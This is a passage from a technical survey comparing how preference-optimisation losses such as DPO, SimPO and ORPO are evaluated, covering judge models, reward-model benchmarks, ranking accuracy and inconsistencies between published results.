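The prompts in AlpacaEval and MT-Bench are mostly harmless, so a model can do well on both while becoming easier to misuse. Researchers test for this separately with benchmarks such as SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests on which Razin and colleagues saw refusals drop sharply after DPO. HarmBench also has harmful requests and can combine them with attacks meant to get around a model's training. A classifier then decides whether the model complied.

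Neither test detects over-refusal, so adding XSTest makes sense. It mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process.

Papers on preference methods often use Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset as their safety test instead, which is weaker evidence. Liao and colleagues report an average win rate of 64.8% for their method and 61.8% for DPO with Llama 3 8B Instruct, based on the dataset's chosen answers. The average covers the dataset's helpful and harmless halves. They saw larger gains on the harmless half, but a judge's preference for one reply over another doesn't measure how often the model gives dangerous help.

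### What recent papers run

AlpacaEval 2 remains the most common choice. Meng and colleagues (2024) used it with Arena-Hard and MT-Bench, and later papers have kept parts of that set. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025) used AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard to test *ConfPO*, a version of SimPO that trains only on the tokens the model is unsure about. Liao and colleagues kept AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, while Melikidze and colleagues kept only AlpacaEval 2 from the set and added three tests with known answers.

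A paper may use only a benchmark's prompts and still report results under its name. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) report results for *PLC-DPO*, a version of DPO for unreliable labels, on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, among others. Their main judge is Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters. The baseline answers come from a model trained with ordinary DPO, so a score of 50% means parity with DPO. The MT-Bench result is also a win rate, so it can't be compared with the usual grade from 1 to 10.

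A reward model is cheap to run and scores each answer separately, so the order of the two answers can't affect the result. Using DPO's answers as the baseline also directly tests whether the new loss is better than DPO. However, the scores can't be compared with those in other papers, and reward models have their own weaknesses, such as giving higher scores to elaborately formatted answers, as RM-Bench showed.

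Cho and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 200 samples from AlpacaEval 2 and 80 prompts from an older set called Vicuna. The table shows the AlpacaEval 2 win rates against DPO for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Method | Reward model as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 61.4% | 56.8% |
| ROPO | 58.9% | 56.5% |
| γ-PO | 51.4% | 51.3% |
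| rDPO | 48.8% | 51.0% |

The methods rank in the same order, which gives the main result some support. However, PLC-DPO's lead over ROPO, another method for noisy labels, shrinks from 2.4 points to 0.25. On 200 samples, 0.25 points equals one verdict changing from a loss to a tie. Both methods still beat DPO in this check, but it gives almost no reason to prefer one to the other.

### Retired judges and software versions

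AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v0.1 depend on specific OpenAI models that may no longer be available. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down gpt-4-1106-preview and gpt-4-0314 in March 2026. If it kept to that date, nobody outside the company can now run either benchmark with its original judge. Losing the models matters less for the baseline answers, which both benchmarks store as text. Ayyagari had a similar problem when planning to compare two versions of Gemini Pro as judges, because Google's platform stopped offering the older one during the study.

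Changing the judge changes the scores even if the ranking of the models stays the same. Dubois and colleagues tried three judges on the AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo had a win rate of 19.3% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 16.7% with Claude 3 Opus and 28.9% with Mistral Large. All three judges ranked the five models in the same order, but those models were far apart in quality.

Models of similar quality are harder to rank. When Ayyagari replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.5 or 4.6 as the judge on Arena-Hard, between 18% and 29% of the model pairs changed order, though this may be partly because some answers were cut off at 2,048 tokens. The judges agreed much more closely on AlpacaEval. A researcher who changes the judge therefore has to judge every method again, including the old ones. This takes fairly little work if the earlier study published its models' answers, since only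 the judging has to be repeated.

A fixed baseline also becomes easier to beat as models improve. In 2024, Meng and colleagues' best model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, already had a length-controlled win rate of 72.4% against GPT-4 Turbo. Once more models win on nearly every prompt, the benchmark will barely distinguish between them. A stronger baseline solves this, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones.

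Software can change a score even when the model and the judge stay the same. According to SourcePulse, reproducing the SimPO results on AlpacaEval 2 requires version 0.6.2 of the benchmark's software, because later versions changed the evaluation. The tokenizer update that led to two start-of-text markers is another example. A paper should report the software version along with the judge, the chat template and the decoding settings.

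When a paper copies older results, few readers can check whether all its scores came from the same judge and software. Liao and colleagues write that they tuned every competing method, but their 24 AlpacaEval 2 scores for DPO, IPO and KTO across four starting models match those from the 2024 SimPO experiments to the decimal. New training runs would almost never reproduce that many scores exactly, so the numbers probably come from the earlier paper. If so, the table compares a new method with scores that are two years older, and any change in the judge or software since then would look like a difference between methods.

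## Checking whether ranking accuracy predicts the quality of generated answers

Ranking accuracy is easier to measure than the quality of new answers, so it would be useful if accuracy predicted quality. There are two questions here, because either a language model or a reward model can do the ranking. The first is whether a language model that ranks existing answers more accurately also writes better ones. The second is whether training with a more accurate reward model produces a better language model. The evidence for the second relationship is stronger, but we can infer little from it about the first.

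### A model's own ranking accuracy and its win rate

Ranking accuracy doesn't work for comparing unrelated models, since GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B Chat get nearly the same raw score. It is more promising for tracking one model through training. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, by Chen and colleagues, reports two experiments that test this use.

In the first experiment, they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and examined checkpoints from the start of training to the point of lowest validation loss. At each checkpoint, they computed the model's win rate on 500 answers it generated to training prompts, as well as its ranking accuracy. AlpacaEval's GPT-4 judge compared the answers with the reference model's. They also measured how far the model's weights had moved from their starting values.

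Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising slightly while the win rate fell. The loss was still falling on both training and test data, so a researcher who watched only the loss would have missed the drop in win rate.

The second experiment changed the influence of the reference model. With $m$ as the trained model's log-likelihood lead for the chosen answer and $c$ as the reference model's lead for the rejected one, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference term in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$:

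$$\mathcal{L}^{\gamma}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(m + \gamma c)\big)$$

At $\gamma = 1$, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss. At $\gamma = 0$, the reference model has no effect, and the loss depends only on the relative likelihood of the two answers under the trained model. The researchers trained nine models for five passes through the data, with $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25, and kept the best checkpoint of each. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, but not when $\gamma$ was lower and the reference model had less influence.

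Chen and colleagues conclude that ranking accuracy tracks the win rate while the model is close to its reference model. They speculate that when the model is further away, pushing the two answers' rewards apart damages the writing ability it learned in pre-training. Likelihood displacement makes this explanation plausible, but neither experiment isolates that cause.

In the first experiment, ranking accuracy rose through most of training, while the win rate rose and then fell. Any quantity that grows steadily during training, such as the number of training steps, would show the same pattern. The result is therefore good evidence that the win rate can peak before the loss reaches its minimum, but much weaker evidence that ranking accuracy itself provides information about the quality of the answers.

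The second experiment has a different problem, because $\gamma$ also changes which pairs the model learns from. Before the first update, $m = -c$, so the weight of a pair in the gradient is $\sigma(\beta(1-\gamma)c)$. The table gives this weight at $\beta = 0.1$ for two invented pairs, one the reference model ranks wrongly by 60 and one it ranks correctly by 60.

| $\gamma$ | Weight of the misranked pair | Weight of the correctly ranked pair |
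|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.998 |

Training starts almost entirely on misranked pairs when $\gamma = 0$, and almost entirely on pairs already ranked correctly when $\gamma = 2$. The *FocalPO* results suggested that badly ranked pairs are a poor use of training effort, so a model with a low $\gamma$ might write worse answers regardless of how far its weights have moved.

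Length is another possible cause. HH-RLHF's chosen answers tend to be longer, so correcting a raw ranking often means making the longer answer more likely. If this also changes the length of the model's own answers, the judge's bias toward certain lengths could change the win rate even if the model's writing ability stays the same.

A better test would train several models to the same distance from the reference model, measured on their outputs instead of their weights, and check whether the ones with higher ranking accuracy write better answers. Tests with checkable answers could show whether general ability had declined. Both existing experiments use a single small model from 2023 and one dataset, and with 500 answers the win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. They are enough to show that higher ranking accuracy does not always mean better answers, but not to show how far from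 the reference model this relationship stops holding.

### Training with different reward models

The second question is easier to test, at least in principle. A researcher can train the same language model several times, changing only the reward model, and compare the results. Frick and colleagues did this to check whether scores on their benchmark, PPE, predict the quality of the trained models' answers.

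Frick and colleagues started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and collected 8,000 prompts, 7,000 from Chatbot Arena and the rest from MMLU-Pro and MATH. The starting model wrote 16 answers to each prompt at varying temperatures, and nine reward models each scored all 128,000 answers. For each reward model, the highest-scoring answer to a prompt became the chosen one, and the rejected answer came from a randomly drawn position in the ranking. The draw was the same for every reward model. The researchers then trained one model with DPO on each of the nine resulting datasets, using identical settings.

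The PPE study put the nine models on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, with the starting model and two other Llama models for comparison. The 12,190 votes produced a score for each model, with a 95% confidence interval of about ±9 points. The table lists these scores alongside the reward models' accuracy on PPE's pairs with checkable answers.

| Reward model | Accuracy on checkable answers | Arena score after DPO |
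|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61% | 1189 |
| No DPO (starting model) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The choice of reward model clearly mattered, but the differences were modest. The best model led the starting model by 38 points, which on the usual Arena scale means it would win about 55% of their decisive comparisons.

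A reward model's size was a poor predictor of its performance. The largest model, with 340 billion parameters, came last, and InternLM2's 7B version did much better than its 20B version despite being slightly less accurate on checkable answers.

Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluation, PPE, and the Arena scores (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the Arena scores. Accuracy on checkable answers was also predictive, especially in mathematics, one of the five subjects covered. How well a reward model ranked PPE's 20 chat models overall had almost no relation to the Arena scores. This makes sense for DPO training, where the reward model has to compare individual answers, so judging each chat model's average quality correctly is of little use.

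The correlation rose by 0.03, to 0.80, when they combined the categories of human-vote prompts in a way that emphasised those where each reward model was weakest. They suggest that a language model can exploit any weakness in its reward model during training. This explanation fits online training better than their experiment, in which the reward model scored a fixed set of answers once. The gain is also far too small to interpret with nine reward models.

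Even the 0.77 is imprecise. With nine data points, its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The correlation between the table's two columns also depends heavily on one model, dropping from about 0.6 to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B.

PPE also had an advantage in this test because Chatbot Arena supplied its human votes, most of the training prompts and the final judges. A reward model that had learned the tastes of Arena's users would do well on all three. Several members of the PPE team had also worked on the Athene reward models, which took the top two places, although blind voting protects against bias in the judging. Correcting the Arena scores for length and formatting slightly weakened their correlation with accuracy on human votes and left their correlation with accuracy on checkable answers unchanged.

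### The negative correlation for RewardBench

For the same nine reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with *lower* Arena scores after training. Frick and colleagues deliberately picked popular reward models with high RewardBench scores, and this kind of selection hides much of the relationship between a test and what it predicts. Similarly, height is a poor predictor of who plays best among basketball professionals, because nearly everyone short has already dropped out. The negative correlation therefore doesn't show that RewardBench favors bad judgement.

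Selection can explain a weak correlation more easily than a negative one. Another likely cause is that developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the first and second RewardBench agreed more closely for reward models they had trained themselves than for other developers' models, which they take as a possible sign of such tuning.

RewardBench 2 doesn't obviously solve the problem. Three of Frick and colleagues' nine reward models are among the leaders that Malik and colleagues list, and the benchmark again ranks them in the reverse order of their Arena scores after DPO. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scores 75.8 on RewardBench 2, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B 73.1 and ArmoRM 66.5, but their Arena scores were 1173, 1176 and 1189. Three models are too few to prove much, and the two Skywork results are practically tied. Still, the Skywork models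 scored seven to nine points higher than ArmoRM on the benchmark without producing a better chat model.

### Best-of-N selection and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 in two other uses of a reward model. The first was best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The language model doesn't change.

RewardBench 2 used a fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B to write 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests, including GSM8K, IFEval and AlpacaEval 2. Each of 113 reward models then chose among the answers and was scored by the quality of its choices. The reward models' average scores on the RewardBench 2 benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores across the seven tests. The factuality domain predicted the test results best, and the mathematics domain was especially informative for mathematics and code. The Focus and Ties domains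 were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures the same skills.

RewardBench 2's high correlation is unsurprising, since choosing the best of 16 answers is close to the benchmark's task of choosing the correct one of four. The 113 reward models also varied widely in quality, which raises the correlation. The correlation of 0.87 therefore doesn't show that RewardBench 2 is a better benchmark than PPE, whose correlation was 0.77.

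Malik and colleagues also ran PPO training with 17 reward models, again starting from the fine-tuned Tülu 3 8B, and averaged the results over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and the version the Allen Institute had trained with DPO scored 60.3.

Very weak reward models gave worse results, so RewardBench 2 scores were somewhat useful for identifying them. Among stronger models the score made little difference, and suitable reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models about as good as the DPO version. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from several settings for each reward model, which may have made the results look more alike than single runs would.

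Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than the rest. They were either built on Llama's own instruction-tuned model instead of a Tülu model, or trained only on Skywork's preference data, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The mismatch in the underlying model had the larger effect, which remained when Malik and colleagues weakened the penalty that keeps the model being trained near its starting point. They advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the reward model.

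This advice may not carry over to DPO. In Frick and colleagues' experiment, InternLM2-7B-Reward came third even though it belongs to a different family from the Llama model being trained, while a Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 brought no improvement. One possible reason is that the reward model ranked only answers from the starting model. In PPO, the language model keeps changing, so the reward model scores answers increasingly unlike its training data.

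### Why an accurate reward model can teach badly

PPO also uses the size of the reward, which ranking accuracy doesn't measure. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward model needs to give different rewards to the answers that the language model writes. They measure this by reward variance, the spread of the rewards across the language model's answers to a prompt. If the variance is low, training is slow, even when the reward model ranks every pair correctly.

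The simplest case shows why. Suppose a model can adjust the probability $\pi(y)$ of each answer through a separate score, as in a softmax, and let $\bar r$ be its average reward. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the reference model, a small gradient step raises the average reward at a rate of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)^2$$

The right-hand side is the reward variance, so the variance limits how fast the model can improve. If all the likely answers get nearly the same reward, the reward provides little basis for training the model to favor one over another.

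Suppose a hypothetical prompt has three possible answers, of which A is the best and C the worst. The language model generates A and B equally often and almost never generates C.

| | Share of outputs | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer B | 50% | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Answer C | Almost 0% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy on the three pairs | | 100% | 67% |
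| Reward variance | | 0.0001 | 0.25 |

The first reward model ranks every pair correctly, but it uses nearly all of its reward range to separate out an answer that never comes up. Ideal RLHF multiplies the odds of A against B by $\exp\big((r(A)-r(B))/\beta\big)$. At $\beta = 0.1$, training with the first reward model raises the share of A from 50% to 55%, while training with the less accurate second model raises it to over 99.9%.

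The same two reward models would work equally well for DPO or best-of-N selection. Both score A above B, so either would label A as chosen for DPO and select A in best-of-N. Reward variance is therefore one possible reason that accuracy predicted best-of-N results well and PPO results poorly. It might also explain the effect of mismatched reward models, since the same reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Confirming that would require measuring the variance in those runs.

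A useful check tests a reward model's accuracy on the language model's own answers and also measures how far apart the scores are. Variance alone doesn't measure quality. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred without improving anything, so a comparison needs rewards on a common scale. A reward model that preferred worse answers by a wide margin would also have high variance, and would quickly train the language model to produce them.

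### How much a separate preference model adds to DPO

The quality of the reward model may also help explain why iterative DPO tends to beat the offline version. Iterative DPO first trains a reward model on the preference pairs. The language model then generates several new answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains the language model on these pairs. The cycle repeats a few times. Researchers have mostly attributed the improvement to the new answers, which let the model learn from its own mistakes.

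Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) argue in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* that the separate reward model, which they call an explicit preference model, deserves part of the credit. They fine-tuned Pythia models on HH-RLHF dialogues and used a larger "golden" reward model, based on Mistral 7B, as the ground truth for both relabeling the pairs and judging the final answers. The explicit preference model and the DPO model were trained from the same checkpoint on the same pairs.

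The explicit model estimated the true preference probabilities more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. It was also better at finding the best and worst answers among 2 to 16 newly generated ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a difference in flexibility explains this. In a test with randomly flipped labels, the implicit model memorised the labels completely while the explicit model stayed at chance level, so an implicit reward can apparently fit noise that a single scoring layer cannot.

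They then built a method, DP3O, that gives offline DPO access to the explicit model without generating any new answers. Let $\hat p$ be the explicit model's probability that the chosen answer is better, and $p_\theta$ the probability according to the implicit rewards of the model in training. DP3O replaces DPO's target of 1 with a softer target $t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DP3O}} = -t\log p_\theta - (1-t)\log(1-p_\theta), \qquad t = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

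At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary DPO. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the explicit model gives the chosen answer a 60% chance, the target is 0.8, and the loss stops widening the reward gap between the two answers once it reaches about 1.4. Ordinary DPO would keep widening the gap, however slight the preference.

The table shows the results for Pythia 2.8B. The win rate is the average of the win rates against the starting model's answers and against the dataset's chosen answers.

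| Method | Average win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 hours |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 hours |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7% | 2.67 hours |

Zhang and colleagues describe DP3O as comparable to iterative DPO, but in this experiment it closed only half of the gap, 4.7 of 9.4 points. That half is roughly what the explicit model contributes on its own, and the rest presumably comes from the new answers. However, the two may reinforce each other, and softer targets could help for reasons unrelated to the explicit model. In a control where an implicit model supplied the soft targets, the results were worse, which supports the claim that the explicit model itself helps.

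The setup probably favors the explicit model, because the judge is also a reward model with a scoring layer, and a student of the same type may learn its preferences more easily than people's. Evidence from outside this setup is more limited. On AlpacaEval 2, DP3O had a higher length-controlled win rate than DPO with both Mistral 7B (17.6% vs. 15.1%) and Llama 3 8B (19.3% vs. 18.2%). The DPO scores come from the 2024 SimPO paper, so part of these differences may be due to how the models were evaluated.

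The experiments with wrong labels give more convincing evidence on whether a reward model's accuracy matters. With 30% of the labels flipped, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO, 54.4% to 49.1%. With 45% flipped, the labels gave the explicit reward model little to learn from, and iterative DPO fell to 11.3%, compared with 37.6% for offline DPO. A poor reward model does more damage when it also chooses the training pairs, because each round builds on the errors of the last.

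DP3O's implicit reward was also more accurate than DPO's in the controlled experiments, so better ranking did accompany better answers there. But this is reward accuracy, which Chen and colleagues did not compare with the win rate. Better targets could explain both improvements, in which case raising the accuracy by some other means might not improve the answers.

### When ranking accuracy is enough

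Ranking accuracy is most useful for diagnosing problems within a single training run. If the score on the training pairs drops well below its starting value, the developer may have swapped the labels or used the wrong chat template. A flat score doesn't necessarily mean that training has failed, since the DPO loss can fall a long way without correcting many pairs. Ranking accuracy is also the right measure for questions about ranking itself, such as whether a new loss corrects more misranked pairs than DPO.

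Deciding which checkpoint to keep, or which of two losses produces the better chat model, requires comparing generated answers. Losses differ in how directly they train the ranking, so one may give higher ranking accuracy without producing better answers. To choose a checkpoint, it makes sense to generate answers to the same few hundred prompts at several points in training, including some well before the validation loss reaches its minimum, because the win rate may peak earlier.

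A reward model's accuracy is more useful, but how far to trust it depends on the use. For best-of-N selection or labelling DPO pairs, accuracy is a reasonable way to shortlist reward models, ideally measured on answers from the language model they will be used with. Differences of a few points between good reward models matter little, and a short training run with each finalist is more informative. For PPO, the developer should also check that the reward model comes from a base model similar to the language model's, and that its scores differ clearly from one of the language model's answers to another. Someone still has to judge the answers the model writes after training.

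## Comparing methods on equal terms

Papers that propose a new loss usually include a table in which the new method beats DPO. Merging several of these tables into one ranking would be unreliable, because DPO's own score on AlpacaEval 2 varies more between papers than most methods' scores differ within a single paper. A fair comparison requires training and judging every method again under the same conditions.

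### DPO's score in different papers

*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) proposes MixDPO and reports a length-controlled win rate of 9.4% for ordinary DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues report 23.4% for DPO in one experiment and 26.8% in another. Both papers use Llama models with 8 billion parameters. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), *AlphaDPO* (2024) and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) also compare their own variants with DPO on such models, and Meng and colleagues did the same for SimPO.

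| Source | Starting model | Win rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* | Llama 3 8B Base, fine-tuned | 9.4% |
| *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* | Llama 3 8B Base | 12.6% |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Base, fine-tuned | 18.2% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Base, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 23.4% |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Base, fine-tuned on UltraChat | 26.8% |
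| *AlphaDPO* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% |
| *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% |
| Meng and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% |
| *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 41.8% |

The starting model explains the biggest jump in the table. Llama 3 8B Instruct is Meta's finished chat model, and it scores about 25% before DPO. The Base models that researchers fine-tuned themselves started much lower, at 3.4% in the MixDPO paper, 6.2% in the SimPO paper, and 6.7% and 10.3% in the two experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues.

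The gains from DPO still differ between papers after subtracting the starting score. DPO added 6 points in the MixDPO paper, 12 in the SimPO paper and about 17 in both of the other experiments. The SimPO paper and Gorbatovski and colleagues both used UltraFeedback pairs for these models, so the choice of preference dataset can't explain the gap between their results. Gorbatovski and colleagues used a newer Llama and tried much smaller values of $\beta$ than most people do. Their 26.8% came from $\beta = 0.003$, whereas a common default is 0.1. Nobody has separated the effect of the newer model from that of the smaller $\beta$.

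*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* also used a different judge, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, instead of the benchmark's original one. Its score for Llama 3 8B Instruct was still within 0.1 points of the SimPO paper's, so the new judge may have made little difference for this model, or another difference may have offset its effect.

Differences in evaluation show more clearly in the scores for Llama 3 8B Instruct before DPO. The SimPO paper reports 26.0% and *AlphaDPO* reports 24.0% for the same public model, before any training by the researchers. The two-point gap must come from how they generated or judged the answers.

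Rankings also differ between papers. With Mistral 7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues found that DPO beat CPO, a loss with no reference model and an added fine-tuning term, by 26.8% to 23.8%, but in *AlphaDPO*, CPO beat DPO by 26.2% to 20.3%.

Some papers keep the AlpacaEval 2 name but change the baseline answers. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reports 64.5% for DPO with Llama 3 8B, measured against an instruction-tuned model instead of GPT-4 Turbo. *MixDPO* (2026), which describes a different method from the MixDPO above, compares each trained model with its own fine-tuned starting point on 425 held-out examples per dataset.

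Published results can also contain simple mistakes. For DPO with Gemma 2 9B, *AlphaDPO* lists a length-controlled win rate of 70.4% and a raw win rate of 66.9%, while *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* lists 66.9% as length-controlled and 70.4% as raw. Two independent evaluations are unlikely to produce the same numbers in reverse, so one of the papers probably swapped the columns.

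### The SimPO comparison and its reuse

Many later papers follow the design of the SimPO study. Meng and colleagues compared their method with about eight others on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each in two set-ups. In the Base set-up, they fine-tuned a base model on UltraChat and then trained it on UltraFeedback pairs, so all the data were public. In the Instruct set-up, they started from a finished chat model and trained it on pairs of its own answers. They tuned the competing methods too, and found that tuning was crucial for every method. The table shows some of the Mistral 7B results, with length-controlled win rates for AlpacaEval 2. R-DPO is DPO with a length penalty.

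| Method | Base: AlpacaEval 2 | Base: Arena-Hard | Instruct: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.4% | 1.3% | 17.1% | 12.6% |
| DPO | 15.1% | 10.4% | 26.8% | 16.3% |
| IPO | 11.8% | 7.5% | 20.3% | 16.2% |
| KTO | 13.1% | 5.6% | 24.5% | 17.9% |
| ORPO | 14.7% | 7.0% | 24.5% | 20.8% |
| CPO | 9.8% | 6.9% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| R-DPO | 17.4% | 8.0% | 27.3% | 16.1% |
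| SimPO | 21.5% | 16.6% | 32.1% | 21.0% |

SimPO has the best AlpacaEval 2 score in both set-ups, but CPO beats it on Arena-Hard in the Instruct set-up. The paper also reports that real users' ratings on Chatbot Arena placed a Gemma 2 9B model trained with SimPO 25th, up from 36th for the model it started from. This supports the claim that SimPO improves a model, but it doesn't compare SimPO with DPO.

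Meng and colleagues encouraged others to adopt their set-ups, and others have done so to varying degrees. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) uses the same types of starting model and the same four settings. *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* trains on the preference pairs that the SimPO team published. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* takes most of the competing scores in its main comparison from the SimPO paper and adds results for its own method.

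Sharing starting models and data removes two of the differences described above, but copying scores from other papers brings the others back. And if everyone develops losses on the same few models and UltraFeedback prompts, the field may end up with losses that work well only on those models and prompts.

### Eight losses in one pipeline

Gorbatovski and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They put eight losses through the same two stages, fine-tuning followed by preference training, and searched over $\beta$ and the learning rate for each. The pairwise losses were DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO, and the pointwise losses, which did not include KTO, were APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT.

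ORPO and ASFT had to change to fit the pipeline, because both normally combine fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage. Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that ORPO's preference term already contains the fine-tuning loss. Let $p_w$ and $p_l$ be the average token probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers. Writing out the odds gives

$$-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w}{1-p_w}-\log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}\right) = -\log p_w-\log(1-p_l)+\log\big(p_w(1-p_l)+p_l(1-p_w)\big)$$

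The first term on the right, $-\log p_w$, is the fine-tuning loss per token. ORPO adds this loss again, so a model that has already been fine-tuned may not need the extra copy. This was tested on Llama 3.1 8B, using only UltraFeedback data for both stages.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Original ORPO in one stage | 14.8% | 8.4% |
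| Fine-tuning, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then only ORPO's preference term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

A separate fine-tuning stage did not improve ORPO while the loss kept its own fine-tuning term. When Gorbatovski and colleagues removed that term from the second stage, ORPO performed as well as DPO. However, this version gives up ORPO's main advantage, which was needing only one stage.

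They also added a parameter $\beta$ to ORPO and ASFT to scale the log-odds. For 8B models, tuning $\beta$ raised ORPO's win rate by another 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. In an earlier paper that compared DPO at its best $\beta$ with ORPO as published, those 3.5 points would have looked like an advantage of the DPO loss.

For the main comparison, Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B) on UltraChat and then trained them on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the Llama models. The last column averages the three best settings of each method.

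| Method | Type | 3B, best setting | 8B, best setting | 8B, average of best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 11.4% | 26.8% | 26.2% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 11.2% | 28.2% | 27.1% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 10.6% | 27.7% | 27.0% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 10.7% | 28.3% | 25.7% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 10.4% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 10.3% | 23.2% | 22.5% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 10.6% | 23.2% | 22.8% |
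| ASFT | Pointwise | 10.6% | 20.8% | 20.3% |

At 8B, the four pairwise losses are within 1.5 points of each other and well ahead of the pointwise ones. SimPO's lead over DPO, which reached 6.4 points in the SimPO paper, is less than one point here. ORPO ranks first when methods are compared by their best setting, but last among the pairwise losses when they are compared by their best three, so its lead depends on one good run. On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise one on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

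The methods barely differ with the 3B model. They also performed similarly on TL;DR summarization with that model, where summaries from seven of the eight methods beat the human-written ones more than 90% of the time. APO-Zero, a pointwise method, had the highest win rate at 92.6%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues report $p = 0.014$ for the pairwise advantage at 8B. This is the fraction of the 70 possible divisions of the eight methods into two groups of four that produce a gap at least as large as the real one. When all four pairwise scores exceed all four pointwise ones, only the real division has a gap that large, so $p = 1/70 = 0.014$, the smallest value the test can give. The actual average gap is 5.1 points, but a complete separation by a tenth of a point would produce the same p-value.

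The researchers ran the test on four metrics from three benchmarks, and all four give a p-value of 0.014 at 8B. But the four results come from the same eight models, so they aren't independent. The test also assumes that the researchers chose the groups before seeing the scores. If they noticed the pattern first and then defined the groups to match, the p-value would be much weaker evidence.

Comparing pairwise and pointwise losses that are otherwise alike gives better evidence. ORPO and ASFT both use length-normalised odds, and the pairwise ORPO scored 28.3% to the pointwise ASFT's 20.8%. DPO and NCA both use the log-ratio to the reference model, and the pairwise DPO scored 26.8% to the pointwise NCA's 23.2%. Pairwise losses also matched or beat pointwise ones on mathematics tests, which need no judge, with Qwen 2.5 7B and 14B.

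### Why pairwise losses might do better

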